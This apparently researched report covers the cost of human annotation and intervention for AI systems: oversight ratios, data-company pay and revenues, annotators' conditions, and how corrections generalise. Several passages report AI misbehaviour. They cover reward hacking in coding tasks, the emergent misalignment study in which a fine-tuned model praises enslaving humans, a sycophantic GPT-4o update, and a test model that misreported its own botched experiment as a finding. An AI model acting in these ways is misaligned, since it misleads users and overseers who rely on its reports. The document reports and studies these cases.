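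A better model can need as many interventions per task as its predecessor if people give it longer tasks. Suppose a model needs help once for every eight hours' worth of human work, and people give it eight-hour tasks. Its successor needs help once for every 16 hours' worth, and people give it 16-hour tasks. Each task still involves one intervention on average, but people intervene half as often for the same amount of completed work. If the total amount of work they hand over has also quadrupled, the total number of interventions has doubled.

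Human effort per unit of work could therefore have fallen quickly even though more than half of such tasks needed help. The statistic doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI gave one figure for the whole period and did not report how long interventions took, so a one-line clarification counts the same as an afternoon of debugging. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, where people may have spent time trying to rescue the agent.

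Other measurements suggest that each researcher now supervises more machine work. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, since an agent can spend hours on a mistake, but researchers could hardly check every step at that ratio. Attendance also fell at office hours where several teams helped colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding them.

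People do not necessarily supervise harder work more closely, either. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones among customers who build on its models. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. Claude sometimes misclassified tool uses as having human involvement, so both percentages may be too high. The lower percentage for complex tasks could mean that they needed less help, or that fewer people were in a position to notice when something went wrong.

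### Escalation in customer service

Customer service is closer to the refund example, because an employee takes over the whole case when the system cannot handle it. Casado and Wang describe a hypothetical start-up whose AI handles 80 percent of common requests and whose staff handle the rest. If it received 1,000 such requests a day, 200 would reach a person. If it grew to 10,000 a day and the AI still handled 80 percent, 2,000 would reach a person. The AI would have to handle 98 percent to keep the number at 200.

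Casado and Wang argue that start-ups often fail to make that improvement. Early investors care more about growth than profit margins, so the company hires more people and puts off the difficult work of automating rare cases. By the time margins matter, it has built its whole organisation around those people. In this account, headcount rises partly because investors reward growth, so the rise would not prove that the remaining cases were impossible to automate.

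The argument rests on an illustration, and real escalation rates would need careful interpretation. If the refund model wrongly refuses a customer and the customer gives up, no employee sees the case. A company could lower its escalation rate either by improving the model or by making it harder to reach a person.

### Easier roads and harder tasks

Operators choose where their systems work, which affects every rate they report. Cruise (2022) told California's regulator that it had first proved its cars in simple environments and then gradually increased scale and complexity. It was then asking to carry passengers at all hours, at up to 35 miles an hour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw driverless Waymo and Cruise cars every time he left his San Francisco home in 2022 and most of 2023, but never on his own block, which is difficult even for human drivers. Kohen advised robotics companies to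 look for the narrowest environment that still offered a large return.

Driving on easier roads can reduce how often cars request help, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a car requests help once per 100 miles on easy roads and ten times per 100 miles on hard ones. If it drives equally on both, it averages 5.5 requests per 100 miles. If the company expands mainly in easy suburbs, and 90 percent of the driving is there, the average falls to 1.9. The car still requests help ten times per 100 miles on hard roads, so the average would rise again if the company shifted more of its driving to them.

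Users tend to counteract this by giving agents harder work as they come to trust them. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that this could explain some of the rise in interruptions among experienced users. Trust also affects how long people let an agent run. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, but if capability were the only cause, one would expect jumps at each new model release.

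To separate these effects, a developer would have to test successive versions on the same roads or tasks, with the same rules for requesting help. Anthropic's internal success rate is for a fixed category of difficulty, but its count of interventions covers all sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

### How far are cars a fair comparison?

A company can keep people available for rare cases without employing one per machine, as self-driving car companies do. Their remote workers can be inexpensive to employ because the questions are usually short and many adults can answer them. Waymo requires a driving licence and a clean driving record, then trains and tests its agents for each kind of request. An annotator who teaches a model about contract law or medicine needs scarcer and more expensive knowledge.

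Robotaxis do one job, and they meet new situations mainly when the company enters a new city or a new kind of road. A language model may do many different jobs, such as processing refunds and running payroll, and customers can give it unfamiliar work at any time. Its failures may therefore come from a much wider range of cases.

In other ways, self-driving cars are a harder problem than language models. Casado and Wang point out that a car must be right even in rare situations, and that it competes with people at perception, which human brains do well on very little energy. A car also has no user to correct its mistakes along the way, as programmers do with a model's code, so a language model is more comparable to a car when a company lets it issue refunds by itself.

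A self-driving car that cannot proceed can stop and request help. Kohen described this as a choice of threshold, where a robot with 99 percent confidence in what it detects carries on, while one with 30 percent confidence may call for a person. This works only if the machine's confidence is a good indication of whether it is right. A language model can give a wrong answer without any sign of low confidence, and then nobody intervenes and the failure is not counted.

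Remote assistance figures cover the work of helping a deployed system but exclude the work of training it. Waymo credits continuous improvements to its driving system for the fall in requests per mile. If some of those improvements came from paying people to label more examples of rare situations, the company reduced remote assistance per mile partly by adding annotation work.

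## What does the human work cost?

In the labour formula, h is the number of hours people spend on each kind of case that reaches them, and w is the cost of an hour. Both vary greatly. Someone can label a short comment in about ten seconds for less than ten cents, while a developer may pay $300,000 for a simulated workplace before anyone has written the tasks for it. Several firms that once sold mainly labels now sell simulated workplaces too, so prices from a few years ago can be far below the cost of current work.

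### From labels to simulated workplaces

Simple labels remain very cheap. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues hired six German speakers to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The workers came through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and earned £9 (about $12) an hour. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416 including Prolific's fee, or about 8 cents per comment. Some comments went to several workers, so the team bought 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours. Each judgement took about 11 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

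More than half of these judgements went into a test set of 1,200 comments. The team needed dependable answers for these, so three or six people labelled each one, while the 3,800 training comments got one label each. The workers still often disagreed about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. They had agreed even less in an early trial with a single overall question, so the researchers split it into two simpler ones. The $416 does not include the time spent on this design work.

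Writing a rubric takes hours. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data, many of whom worked for Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals for AI developers. On one project, hundreds of people spent several hours on each task, writing a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a rubric listing in detail what made the answer ideal. On another, a retail expert had to invent requests that the model would fail, and at first had eight hours for each. At $45 an hour, a request that took the full eight hours would cost $360 in pay.

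Several people may work on the same task. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who also works for Mercor. Her team of 40 writes instructions based on fictional cases. One instruction is to write the social history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information for training. An estimate of h that counted only the first team would be much too low.

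Mercor also has groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out the work of an office. Each group gets its own email, calendar and chat, and produces a hundred or more documents about an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. Another group then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails. One worker recalled working 16 hours a day for several days in a row. If five people worked those hours for three days at $45 an hour, the documents alone would cost $10,800.

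Copies of software can cost more still. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000. Companies hire overseas developers to imitate sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Three hundred would cost $6 million, but an AI company pays only once and can reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a more complex product such as Slack, an office messaging system.

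| Work | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a comment is hostile | About $0.08 per comment | 2026 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Inventing a request that defeats a model | $160 to $360 in pay, for 3.5 to 8 hours at an assumed $45 an hour | 2026 | Hours from 科技迷M |
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | About the start of 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
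| Faithful copy of a complex product | About $300,000 | About the start of 2026 | Barber and Denain |

The last two prices are for practice environments, and one copy of an office program may hold hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website adds about $67. In programming, each environment often contains only one task, because setting up a code repository is relatively cheap.

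### Why does an RL task cost hundreds of dollars?

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and the rest in writing. Nearly all the quotations are anonymous, and the interviewees who sell environments have an interest in making their work sound difficult. However, a researcher at one of the newer laboratories, which buy such work, confirmed the range of $200 to $2,000 per task. The same researcher or a colleague in a similar post had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and one founder said that contracts often reached seven figures a quarter.

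Much of this money pays for checks against reward hacking. In a programming task, for example, the model may find a later version of the code in the repository and copy the fix, so the builder has to remove that version and test the task again. Several interviewees called resistance to such tricks the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less likely to use them over the previous year.

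A task that the model always fails may be impossible. One founder's answer was a blind solve, in which another annotator attempts the task without having seen the solution. If that person succeeds, the task is feasible. A blind solve of the refund request might take a few minutes, but for a task that takes eight hours it would cost $360 at $45 an hour or $1,200 at $150 an hour. If the annotator failed, the builder still would not know whether the task was possible.

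METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has a similar difficulty. In January 2026 its test collection included 31 tasks that should take a skilled person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five. One attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours, or about $31,000 at $150 an hour. That is not much for a research organisation, so the shortage probably has as much to do with finding and supervising suitable people as with their wages.

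A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed also said it was hard to find people who could oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they were not using a language model to do it. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. Interviewees thought the best task builders knew the subject, knew how people really used the software and had spent a lot of time with current models; a doctor may have only the subject knowledge.

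Cheap work can end up costing developers more than it saves. One laboratory researcher complained that many sellers have AI quickly write a faulty copy of a website, which is useless for training. Mechanize, a company that builds programming environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A developer who saves $500 by not checking a task therefore risks wasting several times as much on computing if the task teaches the model to cheat. This helps to explain why developers pay $2,000 for some tasks, and why prices may stay high even if more people offer to write them.

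The price also depends on who else can use the result. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as deals that let the builder sell to other laboratories. Suppose an exclusive task costs $2,000 and a shared one $450. A builder who sells the shared task to five laboratories earns $2,250, and the same human work helps to train five models.

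Ready-made data can be very profitable. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a gross margin of 80 to 90 percent for data that micro1, a competitor of Mercor, can sell to several customers. A developer who buys this data gains no lead over other buyers, so those who want an advantage will probably keep paying for exclusive work. Some developers build tasks themselves to avoid the seller's margin and keep their training plans secret, though they then have to do the supervision too.

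### Hourly pay and the cost of a full-time year

Pay depends heavily on the field and on how the developer recruits. The German speakers on Prolific earned about $12 an hour for work that required no professional background. A job advertisement that led one writer to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour for copywriting. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours at her school job. Yandex, the Russian search company, pays specialists much less than Mercor but has a reputation for steadier work, according to the Turkish news site bianet.

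The developer's bill also includes the intermediary's share. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor charges, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the same range for Handshake, a graduate job site that now also sells training data. Contractors' share at Micro1 appears to be similar. Inc. Russia says the company keeps 60 to 70 percent, but also reports net revenue of $150 million to $200 million out of $500 million, which would mean it keeps 30 to 40 percent.

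A full-time year is about 2,000 hours. The specialist's rate in this table is an assumption, chosen to represent an expensive professional such as a doctor or lawyer:

| Worker | Hourly pay | Pay for a year | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rater on Prolific | $12 | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| Writer | $45 | $90,000 | $129,000 to $150,000 |
| Specialist | $150 | $300,000 | $429,000 to $500,000 |

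For the rater, the last column uses Prolific's fee in the TikTok study, which was a quarter of the bill. For the others, it assumes that the worker gets 60 to 70 percent of the bill. When an intermediary keeps the other 30 to 40 percent, the client pays 43 to 67 percent more than the worker receives, which is easy to overlook when comparing wages with prices.

These rates change the bill in the first invented example for the labour formula, where people spent 10 hours on each of 10,000 kinds of case at $50 an hour, for a total of $5 million. With writers paid $45 an hour, the bill would be $6.4 million to $7.5 million, and with specialists paid $150 an hour, it would be $21 million to $25 million. The number of hours matters even more. If each kind of case needed 40 hours of a specialist's time, the bill would be $86 million to $100 million.

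Part of the intermediary's share pays for recruiting, supervision and software. Mercor had around 400 full-time employees when Bloomberg reported on it. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on those employees' salaries. Developers can avoid the intermediary's margin by employing annotators themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for this and that xAI has hired AI tutors since its launch.

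Wages need not rise when developers want more annotators. Many educated people are short of work, and some of them lost it to AI. In August 2025 Handshake found that advertised jobs on its site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26 percent. A large supply of writers and recent graduates probably helps keep their pay down, but specialists with full-time jobs have fewer spare hours. Melania Poonacha, a doctor whom El Cronista interviewed, works 50 to 60 hours a week at a hospital and about 10 more for Mercor on her days off. To get 40 hours a week from someone like her, a developer would have to pay enough to replace a hospital salary.

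### How many people do the firms pay?

Mercor publishes more about its workforce than its competitors do. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day*, wrote that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That is about $14 million a week, or about $470 per person. A contractor would earn this in a little over 10 hours at $45 an hour, or in about three hours at $150.

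If all 30,000 contractors had worked 40 hours a week, their average pay would have been under $12 an hour. Mercor's American workers describe far higher rates, so most contractors were probably part-time. The average could also be low because Mercor pays people in dozens of countries, and it has not published how pay or hours vary between them. At an average of $45 an hour, the workforce would have done about as much work as 7,800 full-time employees.

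The figure of $2 million a day is consistent with Mercor's revenue. It amounts to $730 million a year, and if contractors received 60 to 70 percent of the bill, customers were paying between $1.04 billion and $1.22 billion a year. Mercor said it had passed an annual revenue rate of $1 billion earlier in the year.

By August, daily payments had doubled. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, puts them at more than $4 million for 30,000 contractors. If that number of contractors was current, average pay had risen to about $930 a week, equal to 21 hours of work at $45 an hour. If the number of contractors had also doubled, the average had stayed at about $470 a week.

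The firms advertise much larger numbers. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, and Scale AI, one of the older data companies, claims over 700,000 graduates. The 30,000 people active at Mercor in a week are less than 1 percent of its network. A large network gives the company a choice of candidates when a laboratory suddenly wants experts in a new field, but its size is a poor measure of how many people have work.

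Company revenues are easier to find, although most are annual rates, which multiply a recent month by twelve:

| Firm | Revenue before paying workers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year | October 2026 | Estimate by the research firm Sacra; the chief executive gives the same figure |
| Handshake's AI business | Nearly $1 billion a year | 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances |
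| Surge | Close to $1 billion a year | January 2026 | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year | 2026 | A source who spoke to TechCrunch |
| Scale AI | Over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |

A growing company's annual rate can be much higher than the money it has received. Sacra reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, an average of about $102 million a month. By June its annual rate had reached $2 billion, or $167 million a month. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes the chief executive's claim of $250 million in the latest month, which gives the $3 billion rate. After paying its contractors, Mercor would keep about $75 million to $100 million of that month's sales.

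Handshake has grown quickly too. Its annual revenue rate from AI training rose from no more than $10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year, and was $550 million in January 2026, the sources told The Information. Its chief executive has said he can already see $2 billion ahead. Scale lost business after Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025. Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were buying. They moved to competitors, so Scale's losses were not a sign of weaker demand. Turing sells copies of user interfaces as well, but Kourabi and Patel do not estimate its revenue.

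Rapid growth shows that customers are buying much more human work, but not whether each case needs more of it. Revenue would double if customers brought twice as many cases, if each case took twice as long or if an hour cost twice as much. Mercor's customer count more than doubled in a year to over 100, and some of these customers are companies outside the AI laboratories that want to test or train models on their own work. Foody argues that such companies will keep needing experts because each has its own systems, policies and standards. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but the refund clause is an example of what he means. When these companies pay for the work themselves, the laboratories don't bear the cost.

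### Why do few annotators work full-time?

Annotators often cannot get full-time work even when they want it. 科技迷M describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. She enjoyed her first project for Mercor, which paid well, and began saving for a deposit on a flat. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over.

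Her next project had too few tasks to go round. A manager would announce that work was coming in half an hour, and everyone would rush to claim it before it ran out. A later project resembled her first, except that she also had to find questions the model got wrong, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly all the workers in the report described this pattern of rising demands, shorter deadlines and lower pay.

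A communications specialist told bianet that she had been billing 20 hours a week until the client cut the time for each task and the number of workers on the project tripled. She billed three hours in total in her last two weeks. She could not bill for the time she spent refreshing the page and hoping for a task. Longer projects can also end abruptly. A consultant for Yandex was one of 30 people who learned by email that a project he had worked on for two years was over.

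Kourabi and Patel write that contracts typically last at least a quarter and can be full-time. This may be consistent with the workers' experience, since a laboratory can have a three-month agreement with a data company that doesn't guarantee any individual worker hours. Contracts also vary, and people with a grievance may be more willing to speak to reporters.

The hours are probably irregular because of how developers buy data. A laboratory finds a weakness in a model, orders tasks that address it, and needs no more of them once the model has improved. Permanent staff would still need to be paid when idle between orders. SparkAI, which kept people ready to help tractors and robots, reduced the same problem by sharing workers between customers. Data companies can instead leave contractors to wait without pay. An annotator who bills 20 hours at $45 and spends another 10 waiting earns $30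 an hour over the full 30 hours, although the data company records a cost of $45 an hour.

Recorded hours can also be misleading because workers hid some of the time they spent. The retail expert's time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. At $45 an hour, the cost of a task would fall from $360 to about $158. Practice may account for some of this drop. Mercor monitored workers with a program called Insightful, which recorded everything they did on their computers. Chris, a former television writer, switched it off while he read instructions. When he ran over the limit, he switched it off again and finished the work unpaid.

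The retail expert also switched it off, but she did so to ask chatbots how to make her questions harder. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written. Her employer therefore paid for fewer hours and got less of the human expertise it was selling. A fall in h may look like greater efficiency when it partly reflects unpaid work and worse data.

Mercor has defended the monitoring as necessary to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, meaning the use of AI, which all the data companies strictly forbid. Their concern is reasonable, since customers pay for human judgement and Barber and Denain's interviewees had the same worry. But strict time limits give workers a stronger reason to cheat, so the limits may create some of the need for monitoring.

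Mercor presents its treatment of contractors as a serious responsibility. Brazeal and Shimozawa, who work on its payment system, write that a failed payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent. They also acknowledge that project leaders had recorded some bonuses by hand in spreadsheets and could forget or mistype the amounts. The company now records on its platform who approved each bonus and gives contractors a page where they can follow their payments.

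Some people find the arrangement useful. Kozak, for example, does the work in the evenings and still considers social work her vocation. Others have mixed feelings. Mimi, a television writer and single mother, was grateful for the money at first, but then waited five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was about to start.

Courts may eventually require data companies to pay annotators for time spent waiting for tasks. The companies treat most annotators as independent contractors, who generally lack the right to a minimum wage and overtime pay that employees have in the United States. In April 2026, according to bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers, left them unpaid while they waited for tasks and harmed them with disturbing material. The settlement does not establish that the workers were employees, so their legal status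 remains unresolved. Surge faces claims of misclassification and wage theft. Workers have also sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed recordings of their interviews and pictures of their screens.

If data companies had to pay for waiting time, an hour of completed work would cost more. In the example of the annotator who bills 20 hours and waits for 10, the company would pay for 30 hours at $45 and get 20 hours of work, so each hour of work would cost it $67.50 before its own margin. The company would then have a good reason to put fewer people on each project and give them steadier work, which would probably make the increase smaller.

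## Does a model need human examples for every new kind of case?

An hour of a specialist's time is worth more if what the model learns from it also works on kinds of case that no one has annotated. In the labour formula, this lowers f, the share of new kinds of case that the model fails. Annotation limits scaling only if f stays fairly high as N grows. For that to happen, corrections have to be local, meaning that each one fixes the kind of case it was written for and little else.

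Suppose an expert's examples teach the refund model that an outage can extend the refund period. If the model learns only this rule about outages, it will still wrongly refuse a customer whose contract extends the period for late delivery. If it instead learns to read the contract before applying the usual policy, it will handle both clauses and many others. A developer with 10,000 failing kinds of case would need 10,000 corrections if each fixed only one kind, but 500 if each fixed 20.

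### How far a few examples can go

InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French after training almost entirely in English, an early sign that human corrections carry over to new kinds of cases. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples a model needs by training a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and answers, without a reward model. They took most of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves. Human judges found LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 percent of cases.

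Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and that the examples mainly teach it how to present answers. They tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in the 1,000 examples, and it failed four and gave excellent answers to nine. When they added 30 sample conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer conversations rose from 45 to 76 percent.

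LIMA was less reliable where mistakes matter most, giving unsafe answers to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts. Its makers also acknowledged that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. A thousand examples were enough to make a good assistant for ordinary requests, but that success is weak evidence about edge cases.

Reinforcement learning can need even fewer examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a small model practise repeatedly on a single maths problem. Its score on a standard maths test rose from 36 to about 74 percent. One problem cannot teach that much mathematics, so the practice must have brought out skills and ways of presenting answers that the model largely had already. Such practice would probably help much less with a skill that pre-training had hardly covered.

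Developers now report success on some unfamiliar work as well. In an announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Anthropic also says the model outperformed most systems built specifically for robots in a simulation of a two-armed robot. These are the company's claims about its own product, and outsiders cannot check which tasks resembled something in the training data.

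One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an independent trial in which the writer asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six working games on its first try. It did not need an annotator to prepare examples for this keyboard. But this is only one trial, and it was in programming, where developers have concentrated their training.

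### What do more examples add?

If a developer does have to pay for examples, the cost depends on how many each skill needs and of which type. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference data for four skills: summarising posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. Over more than 1,000 training runs, they varied the number of examples for each skill from 100 to 20,000 and the share of demonstrations from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%.

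The main method for preference data was direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the models did best when all of them were demonstrations. With more examples, the models usually did better when a larger share were preference pairs. On three of the four skills, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

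The saving would be large if people were paid to produce the examples. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. At $1 per demonstration, the 20,000 examples would cost about $18,400 and the 5,000 would cost about $3,800. These prices are for simple work, but the ratio between the two totals would be similar for experts if writing an answer still cost one and a half times as much as comparing two.

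Dropping demonstrations completely was a mistake, especially in maths. The untrained model often gave a one-word answer when the task required step-by-step reasoning, and comparisons alone did not teach it that format. Spending even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first largely solved this and improved results on analytical tests by 15 to 20 percent.

Returns also diminish within each type of data. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of more demonstrations followed a power law. In maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. All the models had under 10 billion parameters, and some of the examples were machine-written, so the exact thresholds may not apply to the largest models.

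The study trained and tested each skill separately, so it measures how many examples a known skill needs, which affects h, the hours per case. Examples of summarising might also help with maths, which would affect f, but the study did not test this.

Research on RLHF also finds diminishing returns, though these depend on which part of the process is scaled up. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could produce as many comparisons as they liked. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons made them more accurate and harder for the language model to exploit.

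Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, likewise found that reward models improved with more data and with more varied data. But sampling more answers to each prompt in the final stage of training soon stopped helping, and larger language models gained less than small ones from the same reward model. They concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pre-training. Developers using RLHF may therefore gain more from new kinds of prompt than from more labels on familiar ones.

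### Errors can spread as widely as corrections

One set of bad examples can also damage a model's behaviour in many kinds of case. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

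The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the researchers kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model still behaved well elsewhere. The model trained on the original requests had apparently learned something general about what sort of assistant it was from examples of one narrow fault.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, also reports that a few hundred harmless examples repaired the damage and restored good behaviour in such a model. That suggests a low f for broad traits such as honesty, because a small set of examples can change the model's behaviour in almost all cases. A few hundred examples may not be enough to teach the refund model hundreds of unrelated contract clauses.

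Broad generalisation also makes checking more expensive. A developer who trains the refund model to refuse late requests may want to test whether it has become stingy in other ways, and some of the money saved on training examples then goes to test cases outside refunds.

### When does a model have to memorise rare cases?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical reason to expect some corrections to remain local. His argument concerns programs that sort examples into categories, and runs roughly as follows:

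1. The data contain many kinds of example, and their frequencies have a long tail.
2. However large the training set is, many kinds therefore appear in it exactly once.
3. From a single example, the learner cannot tell whether the kind will come up again or was a freak or a labelling mistake.
4. Because the tail is long, many of these kinds do come up again. A learner that ignores them all loses accuracy, so the best strategy is to memorise them all, including the useless ones.

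The cost of ignoring them has a simple form:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the earlier help desk example, 300 of 10,000 logged requests were the only ones of their kind. If the log follows Heaps' law with β at 0.6, τ₁ is about 0.004 percent, and the 300 kinds together will make up about 1.2 percent of future requests. A learner that got them all wrong would lose about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Another 3 percent of future requests will be of kinds that have not yet appeared, and memorising past cases cannot help with those.

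Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found evidence for this in image recognition. They identified the training pictures that a network got right only if it had trained on that picture. Removing these pictures reduced accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same number at random did.

For language models, the argument applies best to isolated facts. A model can't infer the birthplace of an obscure poet from the other things it has learned. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training data. One large model answered about 25 percent of questions correctly with around ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent with around 10,000. Giving the models a relevant document when they answered made them depend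 much less on what they had memorised.

Feldman's result carries over less well to cases that a model can work out. A model needs to memorise the answer to a rare case only if it cannot predict that answer from other cases, and it can work out the outage case by reading the clause and counting days. Even when a model must memorise an answer, the answer may come from a web page or a company manual rather than an annotator. Feldman's result therefore supports a permanent need for data about rare cases, but gives little reason to think that people must write most of that data specially.

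### Poor transfer and new faults

Training can improve a model's reasoning in one field without improving it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning and tested them on maths, science, planning, coding and ordinary conversation. Most of the models that had improved at maths did not carry the gains over to other fields.

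The training method seems to matter. In a controlled comparison, researchers trained versions of the same model on maths problems alone. Those trained with reinforcement learning often improved at other tasks too, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. This partly supports the current spending on RL environments, because an environment, though far more expensive than a demonstration, may improve the model on a wider range of tasks.

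What the model learned in pre-training also matters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected about 92,000 tasks in six fields. The model improved readily at maths, coding and science, which are common in pre-training data, when it practised in other fields. It usually had to practise logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables directly to improve at them. If this holds for larger models, annotation will be most needed in the specialised workplaces that developers are now entering, such as a payroll department with its own software, because little public text describes them.

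Correcting a model can also make it worse at tasks it could already do. After RLHF, early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including some in reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the last stage of training, which required no new labels.

More recently, it took people to notice a problem with GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The automated test results had looked good, but some expert testers had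 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

If every ten fixes create one new failure that also needs fixing, the developer needs about 11 percent more fixes in total. The figure is slightly above 10 percent because the extra fixes can cause failures too. If every ten fixes created nine new failures, the total would be ten times as large. The studies above do not report this ratio, and outsiders would need a developer's internal records to estimate it.

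### Models on unfamiliar office work

Epoch AI has tested how well models do its own work without human intervention. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had one attempt at each task, with its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get.

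In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work with the rubrics they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. The researchers point out that such work from an employee would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had received many examples of Epoch's graphic style, so more examples of the same sort might not have helped.

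Newer models did not change this conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

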